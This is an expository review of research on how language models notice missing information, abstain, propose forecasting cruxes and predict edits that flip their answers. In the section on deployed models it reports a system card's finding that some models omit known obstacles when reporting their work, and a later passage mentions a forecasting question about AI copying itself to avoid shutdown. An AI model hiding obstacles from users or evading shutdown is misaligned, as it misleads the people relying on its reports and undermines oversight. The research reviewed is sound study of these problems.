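Ordinary documents don't come with equations that a program can search for the missing value, so a person or model has to judge whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, had a model state what specific information was missing instead of simply asking it whether the passage was sufficient, because another model can check a specific claim against the passage.

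A model's claim that a fact is missing needs checking, because models also report gaps that don't exist. In one case, a model was asked about the purpose of a scheme that lets local authorities keep part of the business rates they collect. It judged the passage insufficient, apparently because no sentence used the word "purpose".

The model's reply can also change between runs. In one passage, Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million because of a tour, and the question was how much the band earned from the tour. The model's reply on one run was that the passage was sufficient, and on another that the figure covered all of the band's earnings, not only those from the tour.

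Jain and Garimella's method, identify-then-verify, starts by sampling five replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with enough randomness for the replies to differ. They chose five because disagreement among replies rose sharply from one reply to two and leveled off after four.

The next step is to find a consensus among the replies. A second model converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method keeps the reply closest on average to the others. Counting votes wouldn't work, because "the year isn't mentioned" and "it lacks a specific date" make the same point in different words. If no reply is close enough to the rest, the method can call the passage insufficient as a precaution.

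GPT-4o then receives the passage and the consensus claim and checks whether the passage contains the supposedly missing information. If it finds the information, it judges the passage sufficient. Otherwise it judges the passage insufficient, and the user or a search tool can use the claim to decide what to look for.

Jain and Garimella compared identify-then-verify with two simpler methods. One asks GPT-4o directly for a verdict, and the other asks a model to answer the question or declare it unanswerable. Identify-then-verify was more accurate than both on nine of eleven datasets. Its largest gain over the better of the two was on questions based on BBC material, where accuracy rose from 66.9% to 78.8%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.9%. On HotpotQA, where the simpler methods already did well, the gain was less than one point.

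Accuracy fell on the other two datasets, from 82.9% to 69.5% on SQuAD v2 and from 78.1% to 57.6% on FaithEval, where every passage is relevant but lacks the specific fact that the question requires. This is probably because Jain and Garimella told GPT-4o to accept paraphrases and reasonable inferences as evidence that the information was present. That leniency helps with the business rates but hurts accuracy when a passage comes close to an answer without giving it.

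They treat the strictness of the check as adjustable for each use, since no single setting will suit everyone. For example, the dataset labels the Metallica passage as sufficient, but an accountant would be right to ask how much of the $43.1 million came from the tour.

These accuracies measure the verdict, and a model can correctly call a passage insufficient while naming the wrong gap. FaithEval is the only one of the datasets that states why each passage is insufficient, so GPT-4o could rate how well the named gap matched the real one only on that dataset. Jain and Garimella report that their method produced better matches there than the simpler methods did, although its verdicts were less accurate on FaithEval than on any other dataset.

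Whether a fact is missing also depends on what the model already knows. Jain and Garimella removed the questions that GPT-4o could answer without seeing the passage, which cut HotpotQA from 7,405 questions to 2,291. Deleting the supporting passage from the removed questions would have given GPT-4o no reason to ask anything, because it could already answer them.

### Answering without looking

A model doesn't always look for a missing fact, even when the prompt identifies it and explains how to get it. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave models a table of five candidates and asked whether exactly one qualified. In one version, a candidate qualifies only if every required field is marked "yes". Suppose Ann meets every condition, while Ben meets all but one, which is marked "not supplied". Ann is the only qualifier if Ben's missing entry is "no", but both qualify if it is "yes", so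 the right answer is that the table doesn't establish a single winner.

The instructions defined "not supplied" as unknown rather than false, and prohibited assumptions. They also gave the exact location of the missing entry and allowed one tool call to retrieve it.

Bronder's program tested whether the entry mattered by trying every legal value and working out the correct answer for each. If the answers differed, the model needed the entry, and any definite answer without it was unsupported. The test didn't require the true value, so it could also run as a safeguard while a model is working.

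In August 2026 Bronder reported results for two open models, each tested in one fixed configuration. Gemma 4 31B called the tool in all 512 of its responses. Of Qwen3-32B's 512 responses, 469 called the tool, but 33 (6.4%) gave an unsupported definite answer. In one of the 33, the model first wrote in its reasoning that the missing field could change whether a second candidate qualified. It then excluded that candidate because the field couldn't be confirmed as "yes", the inference the instructions had ruled out.

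The failures depended largely on chance. Bronder ran each of 256 prompts twice with different random seeds. Of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported answer, 29 did so in only one run, so testing each prompt once would have missed many of them.

Bronder then rebuilt each of the 33 conversations up to the unsupported answer and continued it with three different tool replies. Qwen withdrew the answer in all 33 cases when the reply showed that it was unjustified, and kept it in all 33 when the reply supported it. When the reply contained no information, Qwen never withdrew the answer, so an extra turn to reconsider was not enough without the evidence. The three replies differed only in a single character, whose meaning changed from prompt to prompt, so the model couldn't have followed a rule such as "withdraw after an A".

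Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model had evidence for its answers. In an earlier experiment, the model needed the missing entry in 64 cases and gave unsupported answers in 21 of them, 11 of which happened to be right. An automatic rule that fetched the entry after each unsupported answer corrected the 10 wrong answers and provided evidence for the 11 right ones. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and supported answers from 43 to 64.

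The rate of 6.4% applies to one model on artificial tables, and few real documents label their gaps so clearly. All the repairs changed a definite answer to "not established". Bronder didn't test whether evidence would lead a model that had been too cautious to give a definite answer.

### Noticing the gap and carrying on

Qwen's contradictory reasoning resembles what Gu and colleagues saw when models detected a missing premise and then made one up. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) measured how early a missing premise shows up in a model's reasoning. The study paired word problems from GSM-Q with their complete originals and added questions from AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets about when to decline to answer. It tested models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.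 The prompt told the models that information might be missing and that, if it was, they should abstain and stop as soon as possible.

Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues marked the sentences that dealt with missing information and found that the models identified the gap within about the first quarter of their reasoning. Much of the rest may have been repeated attempts to solve an unsolvable problem.

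Reasoning training seems to have caused the problem. Versions of the same models trained to follow instructions, but not to reason at length, did better at abstaining than at answering, though four of the six pairs accounted for most of this difference. Training on problems that always have an answer may teach a model to keep working until it finds one.

People handled the same kinds of question differently from the models. In a study with 83 participants, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that people could usually tell when a question had no definite answer, and took about as long over those questions as over the others. The participants also had to write down what was missing. The models faced an easier test, because a judge model accepted "I don't know", hedging or any request for clarification, whether or not the response identified the missing fact.

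Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with a reward that depends on whether the model answers or abstains correctly and penalizes reasoning that continues after the model has worked out whether crucial information is missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the written reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models could still answer complete questions. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain could be smaller on other kinds of problem.

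### Reading the kind of uncertainty from inside a model

Written reasoning is one place to look for a gap that the final answer doesn't mention. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the model's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes at each token (a word or part of a word). They wanted to separate ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence, with a fourth category for general uncertainty. If the separation works, it would help a system choose whether to ask, search or reword based on the source of its uncertainty, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose.

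They began with lists of words that express doubt or certainty and sorted the words into the four categories. For each word they calculated which direction in the model's internal state makes the model more likely to produce it. This calculation uses a Jacobian, a table of how strongly a small change in each internal number affects the final output, averaged over many ordinary prompts. The direction for a category c is

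b_c = norm(m_c⁺ − m_c⁻),

where m_c⁺ is the average direction of the doubt words in that category, m_c⁻ is the average direction of the certainty words, and norm scales the result to length one. The subtraction removes whatever the doubt words and certainty words have in common. Braun and colleagues then adjusted the four directions so that they stand at right angles. Projecting the internal state onto them gives four readings at every token, which can show where in the reasoning a kind of doubt appears and fades. The method requires no examples labeled as right or wrong.

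Some evidence suggests that models represent these categories separately. Braun and colleagues wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts, where one prompt in each pair created a kind of uncertainty without naming it, and subtracted one internal state from the other to get a direction. When they translated the directions back into words, ambiguity gave "ambiguous", conflicting evidence gave "controversial" and "contentious", and incompleteness gave "cannot" and "unable". Pushing a model's internal state along the four directions made it hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions, which suggests that the directions influence behavior and don't merely accompany it.

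Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, a single score combining these readings with the entropy of the model's word predictions estimated the reliability of answers better than established methods did. But a score can flag wrong answers without correctly identifying the kind of uncertainty. The incompleteness category also covers both information missing from the prompt and knowledge missing from the model. The buyer could supply a missing price, whereas the model would need to search for a fact it does not know. A high incompleteness reading would show that something was missing, but someone would still have to find out what it was.

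### Obstacles that deployed models leave out

Developers of commercial models now describe this ability as a product feature. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks "focused questions when the answer could change the outcome", a criterion close to Howard's definition of valuable information. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer on consequential decisions.

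OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report with a section titled "Blocker Deception", states that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The quotation is from the report's overview, as reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

The word "known" means that the models had already run into the obstacle. If the obstacle was a missing file, for example, a user who receives a finished-looking report won't think to look for the file, even though supplying it might take only a minute.

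## Naming events that would move a forecast

A program can work out that the buyer never supplied the price per crate, but not which event in the next month would best indicate whether the United States will enter a recession. An open-ended question like this has no answer key. One way to test a model on it is to have the model name an event, wait to see whether it happens, and then check whether people's forecasts change. Dai and colleagues built CruxBench on this idea, using betting prices as a proxy for forecasts.

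### From a betting market to a score

CruxBench takes its main questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. If a contract that pays $1 if the answer is yes trades at 24 cents, the implied probability is about 24%. In March 2026 Dai and colleagues downloaded 108,101 markets and narrowed them to 293. They removed markets on sports, cryptocurrency and weather, and markets that lasted less than 60 days or had little trading. They kept only one market per event, and dropped markets whose price stayed close to 0 or 1, since the answer was effectively known already.

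For each question, the researchers randomly chose a 30-day window starting no earlier than September 1, 2025. That date is after the training cutoff of each of the eight models they tested, or after the model's release date if the developer hadn't published a cutoff. Each model received the main question and up to ten news articles from before the window, and couldn't search the web. It had to write one yes/no crux that would resolve within the window, with precise resolution criteria. All the models saw the same articles, but their prior knowledge differed because GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended in September 2021 and Claude Opus 4.6's in August 2025.

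A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then searched news reports to decide whether each crux had resolved yes or no, and when. The resolution time determines which prices count, so another model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the times and made sure that cruxes settled by the same event got the same time.

A crux normally resolved no if the event had not happened by its deadline. In their instructions, Dai and colleagues give the example of a crux about whether NASA would complete a rehearsal before February 16. On February 3, NASA abandoned the first attempt and announced that the launch was moving to March. A rehearsal before the 16th was unlikely but still possible, so the crux stayed open until that date.

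People rechecked about 20 cruxes from each model. They agreed with the yes-or-no verdict in 96.9% of cases, and with both the verdict and the date in 92.6%.

Finally, Dai and colleagues averaged the market price over the 24 hours before the crux resolved and over the 24 hours after. The KL divergence between the two averages is the crux's score, and a model's score is its average over all 293 questions. Polymarket's quoted prices can move without anyone placing a bet, so the researchers gave less weight to new prices when trading was thin.

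### Slightly better than a random moment

Prices move all the time, so the scores need reference points. Dai and colleagues calculated what a crux would score if it resolved at a random hour in the window, and what it would score if it resolved at the hour with the largest shift. The table also includes two other measures of the same price movements, the entropy drop and the average change in price.

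| | KL score (bits) | Entropy drop (bits) | Average price change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.011 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.007 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.010 | 0.009 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.011 | 1.9 |
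| Random hour | 0.007 | 0.009 | 1.9 |
| Best hour in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.199 | 13.1 |

For scale, a price move from 50% to 57.5% scores about 0.016 bits, and a move from 50% to 55% scores about 0.007 bits.

Only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 beat the random hour by a statistically significant margin. However, Dai and colleagues ran eight tests without correcting for the increased chance of a false positive. The simplest correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. Gemini's and GPT-5.4's results would then no longer be significant. Claude's might be, but Dai and colleagues report its p-value only as below 0.01.

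In theory, the entropy drop and the KL divergence have the same average, but on 293 questions they ranked the models noticeably differently. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on both. On the entropy drop, GPT-5.4 fell from third to sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from last to fourth, and no model significantly beat the random hour. The benchmark is probably too small to rank the models below first place.

The KL scores seem to reflect real differences in ability across the whole group. They had a correlation of 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one measure of general ability. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. Part of the correlation may come from how recent each model's knowledge was, since the two Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the oldest training data and the lowest scores. But Gemini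 came second with a cutoff of January 2025, so recent knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cruxes would help three smaller models forecast the main questions. The models forecast from the same news articles, first without a crux and then with one crux and its result. Cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the smaller models' Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176 and raised their AUROC from 0.690 to 0.730.

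No real forecaster could have had this help, because the result of the crux wasn't yet known. The experiment measures how much knowing the result helps, which is the right thing to measure. But it doesn't compare the crux with another fact from the same month, and any news from the future might help a little. Cruxes from all eight models improved the Brier score, including those from models that did no better than a random hour on the market test. Cruxes from models with higher market scores tended to help more, with a correlation of 0.65 for the Brier score, but with eight models a correlation below about 0.71 isn't significant at the 5% level.

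GPT-5.4 was the exception, ranking third on market movement even though its cruxes improved the Brier score only modestly and didn't improve AUROC. Dai and colleagues read its highest-scoring cruxes and found that many concerned announcements or statements of intent. Traders react to an announcement the day it is made, but it may be weak evidence of the final outcome.

### An arrest or a charge

On October 19, 2025, thieves stole jewels from the Louvre. One of the 293 questions was whether any of the jewels would be returned between October 21 and December 31. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed as a crux whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed whether a suspect would be arrested and charged.

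On October 25 the authorities announced two arrests, and the market rose from about 24% to 43%. Claude's crux resolved then and scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek's crux resolved with the formal charges four days later and scored 0.002 bits, because traders had already taken the arrests into account.

The wording changed the score sixtyfold, but it would have mattered much less to someone choosing a question on October 21. A charge implies an arrest, so learning that day that a suspect would be charged would have been about as informative as learning that one would be arrested. With the arrest crux, the same news came four days sooner, which is a real advantage for anyone who has to act on it, but a much smaller one than the difference in score suggests.

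Dai and colleagues found that different models often proposed similar cruxes for the same question. Among closely similar pairs in which both cruxes set a numerical threshold, 84% set different thresholds and 24% resolved differently.

A loose crux can also score well by luck. Another question was whether NewJeans, a pop group in a contract dispute with its label ADOR, would perform again in 2025. The market price jumped on November 12 because of news that the group would return. GPT-5.4 had proposed a crux about formal talks to restart group activities, which scored 0.50 bits. Llama-3.3-70B got the same score with a crux about whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. A forecaster would learn very little from a yes to that, since the members could just as well have announced that they were finished.

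The cruxes from Gemini and DeepSeek were about more specific events, such as new group activities or concert dates, and scored almost nothing because no such event occurred in the window. Claude Opus 4.6's crux, about whether the group would appeal a recent court ruling, scored 0.05.

That single jump accounted for about 13% of GPT-5.4's total score over 293 questions and about 17% of Llama-3.3-70B's, so a few large moves can decide where a model ranks.

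### What else moves a price

A crux gets credit for any other news that moved the price over the same two days, and averaging over many questions doesn't fully remove this problem. Ordinary price movements give even a random hour a score above zero, so a model's margin over that baseline is more informative than its score.

Anticipation can instead make a crux score too low, especially when the event never happens. Of all the cruxes, 64.2% resolved no because the event did not occur in the window. If the French police had arrested nobody, the price would probably have slipped a little each day as an arrest became less likely, leaving traders almost nothing to react to by the deadline. The absence of an arrest could have been informative over the whole month and still have scored close to zero on the day. CruxBench therefore favors sudden events that happen over events whose absence would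 be equally informative.

Dai and colleagues call the hindsight figure of 0.129 bits an upper bound rather than a target. It comes from the hour with the largest of several hundred price movements, chosen after the fact, and that movement may reflect noise or an event that nobody could have foreseen. Claude Opus 4.6 covered only about 7% of the distance from the random hour to that figure, but nobody knows how much of the gap a perfect question writer could close.

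Comparing the cruxes directly with the final outcomes avoids relying on market prices. The cruxes resolved yes in 32.4% of cases where the main question resolved yes, and in 29.5% of cases where it resolved no. The difference, about 3 percentage points, isn't statistically significant. For the three models with the best market scores, the difference was 11 to 12 points, though none of the three differences was significant on its own.

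This comparison probably understates how informative the cruxes were, because it assumes that a yes on any crux makes a yes on the main question more likely. An appeal by NewJeans would have made it less likely. Cruxes like this cancel out the others in the comparison, even if both kinds are useful.

The scores for the Louvre and NewJeans cruxes are single price movements, so only the models' averages estimate the value of information. Those averages are out of date, as no scores for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra had appeared by early December 2026. The existing questions wouldn't test newer models fairly, because the models may have learned the outcomes in training. Dai and colleagues suggest running the benchmark live, on questions that are still open.

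### How people do at the same task

CruxBench didn't test humans, so it can't show whether 0.016 bits is poor by human standards. The closest comparison comes from studies of disagreement about the risks of AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists argued with superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Both groups had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

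In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues followed this up by asking what would move them. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The median answer at the start was 25% among the worried participants and 0.1% among the skeptics.

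Over eight weeks, participants argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and developed four questions for forecasts that took about an hour each.

Participants stated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers worked out the remaining number themselves. With p for the participant's current forecast, q for the chance of the event and p₁ for the forecast if it happens, the forecast if it doesn't happen must be

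p₀ = (p − q p₁)/(1 − q).

In their example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid being shut down, which would raise her forecast to 28%. If that doesn't happen, her forecast must fall to 15.7%. The question is therefore worth about 0.015 bits to her, or 2% of the maximum. Questions of about this value ranked near the top for the worried group. The figure is close to Claude Opus 4.6's average on CruxBench, although Alice's is what she herself expects and Claude's is based on what traders did.

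Because the formula always makes the three numbers consistent, an exaggerated 28% would have gone unnoticed and made the question look more valuable.

People also found the task hard. The median participant's best question was worth 5.3% of the maximum in the worried group and 9.5% among the skeptics. One of the strongest shared cruxes was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for the median pair.

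People apparently discuss many questions whose answers wouldn't change their minds. Six questions had no value as cruxes for the median participant in either group. These included whether US growth would average more than 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI models before release.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best questions tended to be about research on making AI systems do what people intend, while the skeptics gave more weight to lethal technologies and real demonstrations of harmful behavior. Whether an event is a crux therefore depends on who is forecasting, and a market price doesn't show this because it pools everyone's beliefs.

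Both groups highly valued questions about whether people they respected would change their minds. The skeptics' top question was whether superforecasters as a group would change their views, and one of the worried group's best was whether leading alignment researchers would. Such a question can score well without naming any evidence, and it leaves someone else to find the decisive fact.

Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts during the study, and three of them cited the response of governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Yet the median worried participant valued every question about regulation or public concern at under 1% of the maximum. This is only a hint that people misjudge what would change their minds, because the three may have rated those questions higher than their group did, and the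 questions set specific thresholds for 2030.

Careful interviewing seems to help people name events that would change their forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about such events and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then rated how informative 13 of these were, alongside ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were rated more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average.

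Popular questions are a weak baseline, since people often forecast things because they matter in themselves. There were also only eight raters. McCaslin and colleagues say a main drawback of the method is the labor it takes, and suggest that language models could do some of the writing and filtering of questions.

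## Whether models can foresee what would change their own answers

Anyone with access to a model can test its foresight about its own answers by rerunning it, whereas nobody can rerun October 2025 to see how a market would have reacted to a different crux. Researchers run these tests in two main ways. Some sample many responses to one prompt and check whether the model foresaw where the responses would disagree. Others ask the model to edit the prompt so that its answer flips, then try the edited prompt in a fresh conversation. Models without special training rarely foresee the disagreements, and their edits are often too large or too small, but their explanations still carry some information about how they will behave.

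### Comparing a model's own forecasts

Reber and colleagues define cruxes by disagreement among a model's rollouts, so a single rollout can't show which of its assumptions are cruxes. They compared three ways of finding cruxes.

The simplest way to find cruxes is to ask a model for them before it has made any forecast. Another is to give a model one finished forecast and ask which facts the forecast depends on. The method that takes the most computation is to produce many forecasts, show a model every pair, and ask which factual questions the two contradict each other on. Even pairs that reach the same conclusion are useful, because one forecast may favor a team for its careful passing and another may favor the same team despite its careless passing.

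Most of the evidence comes from 59 games in March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. A model with web search wrote three scouting reports on each team. Each forecast used one report per team, and every pairing was used, giving nine forecasts per game. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the forecasts and named and extracted all the cruxes. When it named cruxes in advance, it had all six reports, which included everything the forecasts would draw on.

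Nine forecasts make 36 pairs, which yielded about 160 cruxes per game. Many were paraphrases of one another, and grouping them left about 28 distinct ones. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game on March 7. A crux the model had named in advance was whether free throws would be decisive.

To compare two lists, Reber and colleagues took up to 25 cruxes from each and pooled them. An automatic matcher scored how similar each pair was in meaning, counting two cruxes as a match if settling one would settle the other. A clustering program then grouped the matches. The overlap is the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both lists.

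### What a shuffle of the labels would give

A crux with no paraphrase forms its own cluster, which cannot contain cruxes from both lists. Two good lists may therefore have a low overlap, so the overlap figure needs a baseline.

Suppose a model names two cruxes for the shipment in advance: whether the ship missed its sailing, and whether it left port on schedule. Comparing forecasts gives three more: whether customs will inspect the container, whether an inspection will delay it, and whether anyone has booked a truck. The matcher groups the two sailing cruxes into one cluster and the two customs cruxes into another, and leaves the truck crux on its own. No cluster contains cruxes from both lists, so the overlap is 0%.

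Now keep the clusters and deal the two "in advance" labels at random among the five cruxes. There are ten ways to do this. In four, each pair gets one label, so two of the three clusters are shared. In another four, one label goes to a pair and the other to the truck, so one cluster is shared. In the last two, both labels go to the same pair and nothing is shared. The average is

(4 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 + 2 × 0)/10 = 40%.

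The shuffle baseline is the overlap to expect if both lists came from the same pool of cruxes. It is a harder standard to meet than "shuffle" suggests, because a model that named cruxes at random would score close to zero. A score below the baseline means the lists tend to cover different things.

### Two lists with little in common

The table gives the average overlap with the cruxes found by comparing forecasts, followed by the shuffled baseline.

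| | Named in advance | Taken from one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 59 basketball games | 13.4% (baseline 39.2%) | 18.8% (baseline 25.1%) |
| 15 Metaculus events | 39.9% (baseline 70.9%) | 48.5% (baseline 44.0%) |

In basketball, the cruxes named in advance fell below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games. Their median overlap with the cruxes that came from comparing forecasts was 10.5%, and nine games had no overlap. Two random halves of the second list overlapped 3.4 times as much as the two lists did, so the low overlap was not simply because the second list was too scattered to match.

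One finished forecast was a better guide than a list made in advance. A forecast yields only about 12 cruxes, and these matched 28.6% of the cruxes found by comparison, when a random sample of the same size would have matched 37.8%. The 25 cruxes named in advance matched 25.7% of the same set, when a random sample of 25 would have matched 68.4%.

The Metaculus result is harder to interpret than the basketball result, which comes from the better test. For questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, GPT-5 nano ran fresh web searches before every forecast. GPT-5.4, which named the cruxes in advance, was more capable but saw only the text of the question. When forecasting whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, GPT-5 nano cited the restructuring of a rival, Spirit Airlines, which GPT-5.4 could have known about only from its training. A second set of advance cruxes also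 changed the gap by about ten percentage points, so 15 events are too few to establish its size.

Vagueness explains part of the basketball gap. Of the cruxes found by comparison, 91% stated a specific number, such as the 23 turnovers, but only 32% of those named in advance did. When Reber and colleagues asked for specific cruxes, 97% of the cruxes named in advance stated a number, and the gap shrank from 24.7 points to 16.4. It shrank only because the baseline fell, while the overlap stayed at about 17%. The model named specific facts, but mostly not the ones on which its forecasts differed.

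It is less clear that this is a failure of self-knowledge. In the paper's example prompt, which is about basketball, Reber and colleagues ask where "reasonable analysts" would disagree, not where the model's own forecasts would. When they varied which model wrote the forecasts and which named the cruxes, a model was only about one point better at anticipating its own forecasts than another model's. So these models seem to be bad at foreseeing where forecasts will differ, whichever model writes them.

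All the models that named cruxes for basketball were fairly small. Three open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, also fell below their baselines, by 7 to 16 points. Nobody has reported the same test on a leading model.

The result also depends on a single automatic matcher, which Reber and colleagues checked against another model's judgments but not against people's. The other model judged 2,000 pairs of cruxes and found only 34 matches, of which only three linked one list to the other. Matches between the lists determine the overlap, and with only three to check, the matcher's accuracy on them is essentially unknown.

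For anyone making a decision, the most important limit is that every crux counts equally. Whether Iowa State forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game may have divided the forecasts but had little effect on any of them. Reber and colleagues didn't change disputed facts and rerun the forecasts, so the cruxes the model failed to name could be mostly trivial. They suggest weighting each crux by its value of information, which would answer this objection.

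Whether or not models can foresee what would change their answers, comparing forecasts is cheap enough for decisions that matter. The 36 comparisons for one game cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents, not counting the forecasts themselves. Five of the nine forecasts were enough to find 61% of the distinct cruxes.

### When every forecast agrees

A fact can be decisive even if all rollouts agree about it. For example, every rollout might give a 25% chance that the buyer's ship missed its sailing. Whether the ship missed it is then not a crux of the model's reasoning, but checking might still let the buyer cancel the backup order.

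Agreement is more dangerous when the rollouts share a mistake. If an old email states that the ship left on time, every rollout may accept this but disagree about customs. Comparing the rollouts would then lead the buyer to ask about customs, even if the ship never left port.

Rollouts can also disagree about settled facts. The number of turnovers on March 7 was on record, but two forecasts based on different scouting reports could differ over it because only one report gave the figure. Disagreement among rollouts is therefore a good sign of where a model's reasoning is unstable, but a poor guide to which facts are worth checking.

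A list named in advance can therefore be useful even when the overlap is low. In the shipment example above, the model scored 0% for naming the sailing, but the sailing was the right thing for the buyer to check, and CruxBench could have given the model credit for it.

### Edits that are too large or too small

Editing the prompt gives a more direct test, because the edit either flips the model's answer or doesn't. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) applied an early version of this test and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that the edits a model writes don't always change its prediction.

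But a model can pass this test too easily. If it rates a patient's risk of heart disease as high, it could describe a healthy patient and correctly predict that it would rate that patient's risk as low. A doctor would learn almost nothing about why the model gave the original rating. The doctor would learn more from being told that the rating would change if the patient's blood pressure were 125 instead of 135.

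Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore also measured the size of the edits. They asked seven models whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each case had two to four features, and each dataset contained every combination of their permitted values, up to 1,936 cases. This let the researchers get a model's answer for every case and find the smallest edit that would have flipped each answer.

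They measured an edit by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaging across features. Suppose a model values a house with three bedrooms, two bathrooms, two floors and 3,000 square feet at under $1.5 million, and would change its answer at 4,500 square feet. Areas in the dataset run from 500 to 10,000, so the smallest edit has a size of

(1,500/9,500)/4 = 0.04.

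If the model instead proposes five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, the edit is 0.64 in size. It flips the answer but overshoots by 0.60.

Real models behaved similarly. When it was free to make any edit, OpenAI's o3 flipped its answer every time, but it overshot by an average of 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on houses and 0.50 on heart disease. In 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive enough, it proposed the largest house the dataset allowed. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of edits were the smallest possible.

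Mayne and colleagues then asked the models for the smallest edit that would flip their answer, and explained how they would measure it. The models tended to change too little. On the income task, the average share of edits that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. On house prices, Llama 3.3 70B's share fell from 100% to 15%. The edits that did flip the answer were close to the smallest possible, mainly because those cases were already near the threshold. No model found the smallest edit in more than 32% of cases on any task.

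The models' thresholds were stable enough to predict. The researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways and had Llama 3.3 70B answer each version. Of the edits that had originally failed, 91.4% failed on all 50 versions. The arithmetic was also not too difficult, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the closest of four houses at least 98% of the time.

A doctor who relied on these edits could be misled. If an edit is too large, the doctor could think a patient must change far more than necessary, and if it is too small, the doctor could wrongly expect a slight improvement to change the rating.

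### Reversing a film review

Language models seem to do better on text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model classified a film review as positive or negative, edited the review as little as possible to reverse its own classification, and then classified the edited version. In a separate task, it judged whether one sentence followed from another.

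Larger models did far better. With a plain prompt, the smallest Llama model reversed its verdict on 3% of the reviews and the largest on 82%. The smallest and largest Qwen models did so on 17% and 94%. On average, the share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success at finding edits that were both effective and small.

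The tasks probably explain the difference. In an example from the prompts, the edit changes a review's description of a film from dull and predictable to engaging and enjoyable. Anyone who understands English can predict that a competent classifier will now label the review positive. The model can therefore make the edit using the meanings of the words, without any information about its own threshold. A larger model is better at both classifying and reversing reviews, so it would succeed more often even without special knowledge of itself.

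Kalyvas and colleagues also couldn't find the smallest edit that would have worked, because the number of possible reviews is practically unlimited. Instead, they measured how much of the original review was left unchanged. The largest Qwen model changed about a fifth of the text, though changing one well-chosen word might have been enough.

Their main addition is a measure of whether models edit the parts of the text that people consider important. It is the share of a model's edits that fall inside passages human annotators had already marked as supporting the correct label. On film reviews with a plain prompt, the share was 54% for the largest Qwen model and 29% for the smallest.

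This measures whether a model agrees with people, not whether it identifies what influenced its answer. Nobody would mark the parameter names that misled Gemma in Karvonen and colleagues' example, so a model that correctly named such an influence would score badly.

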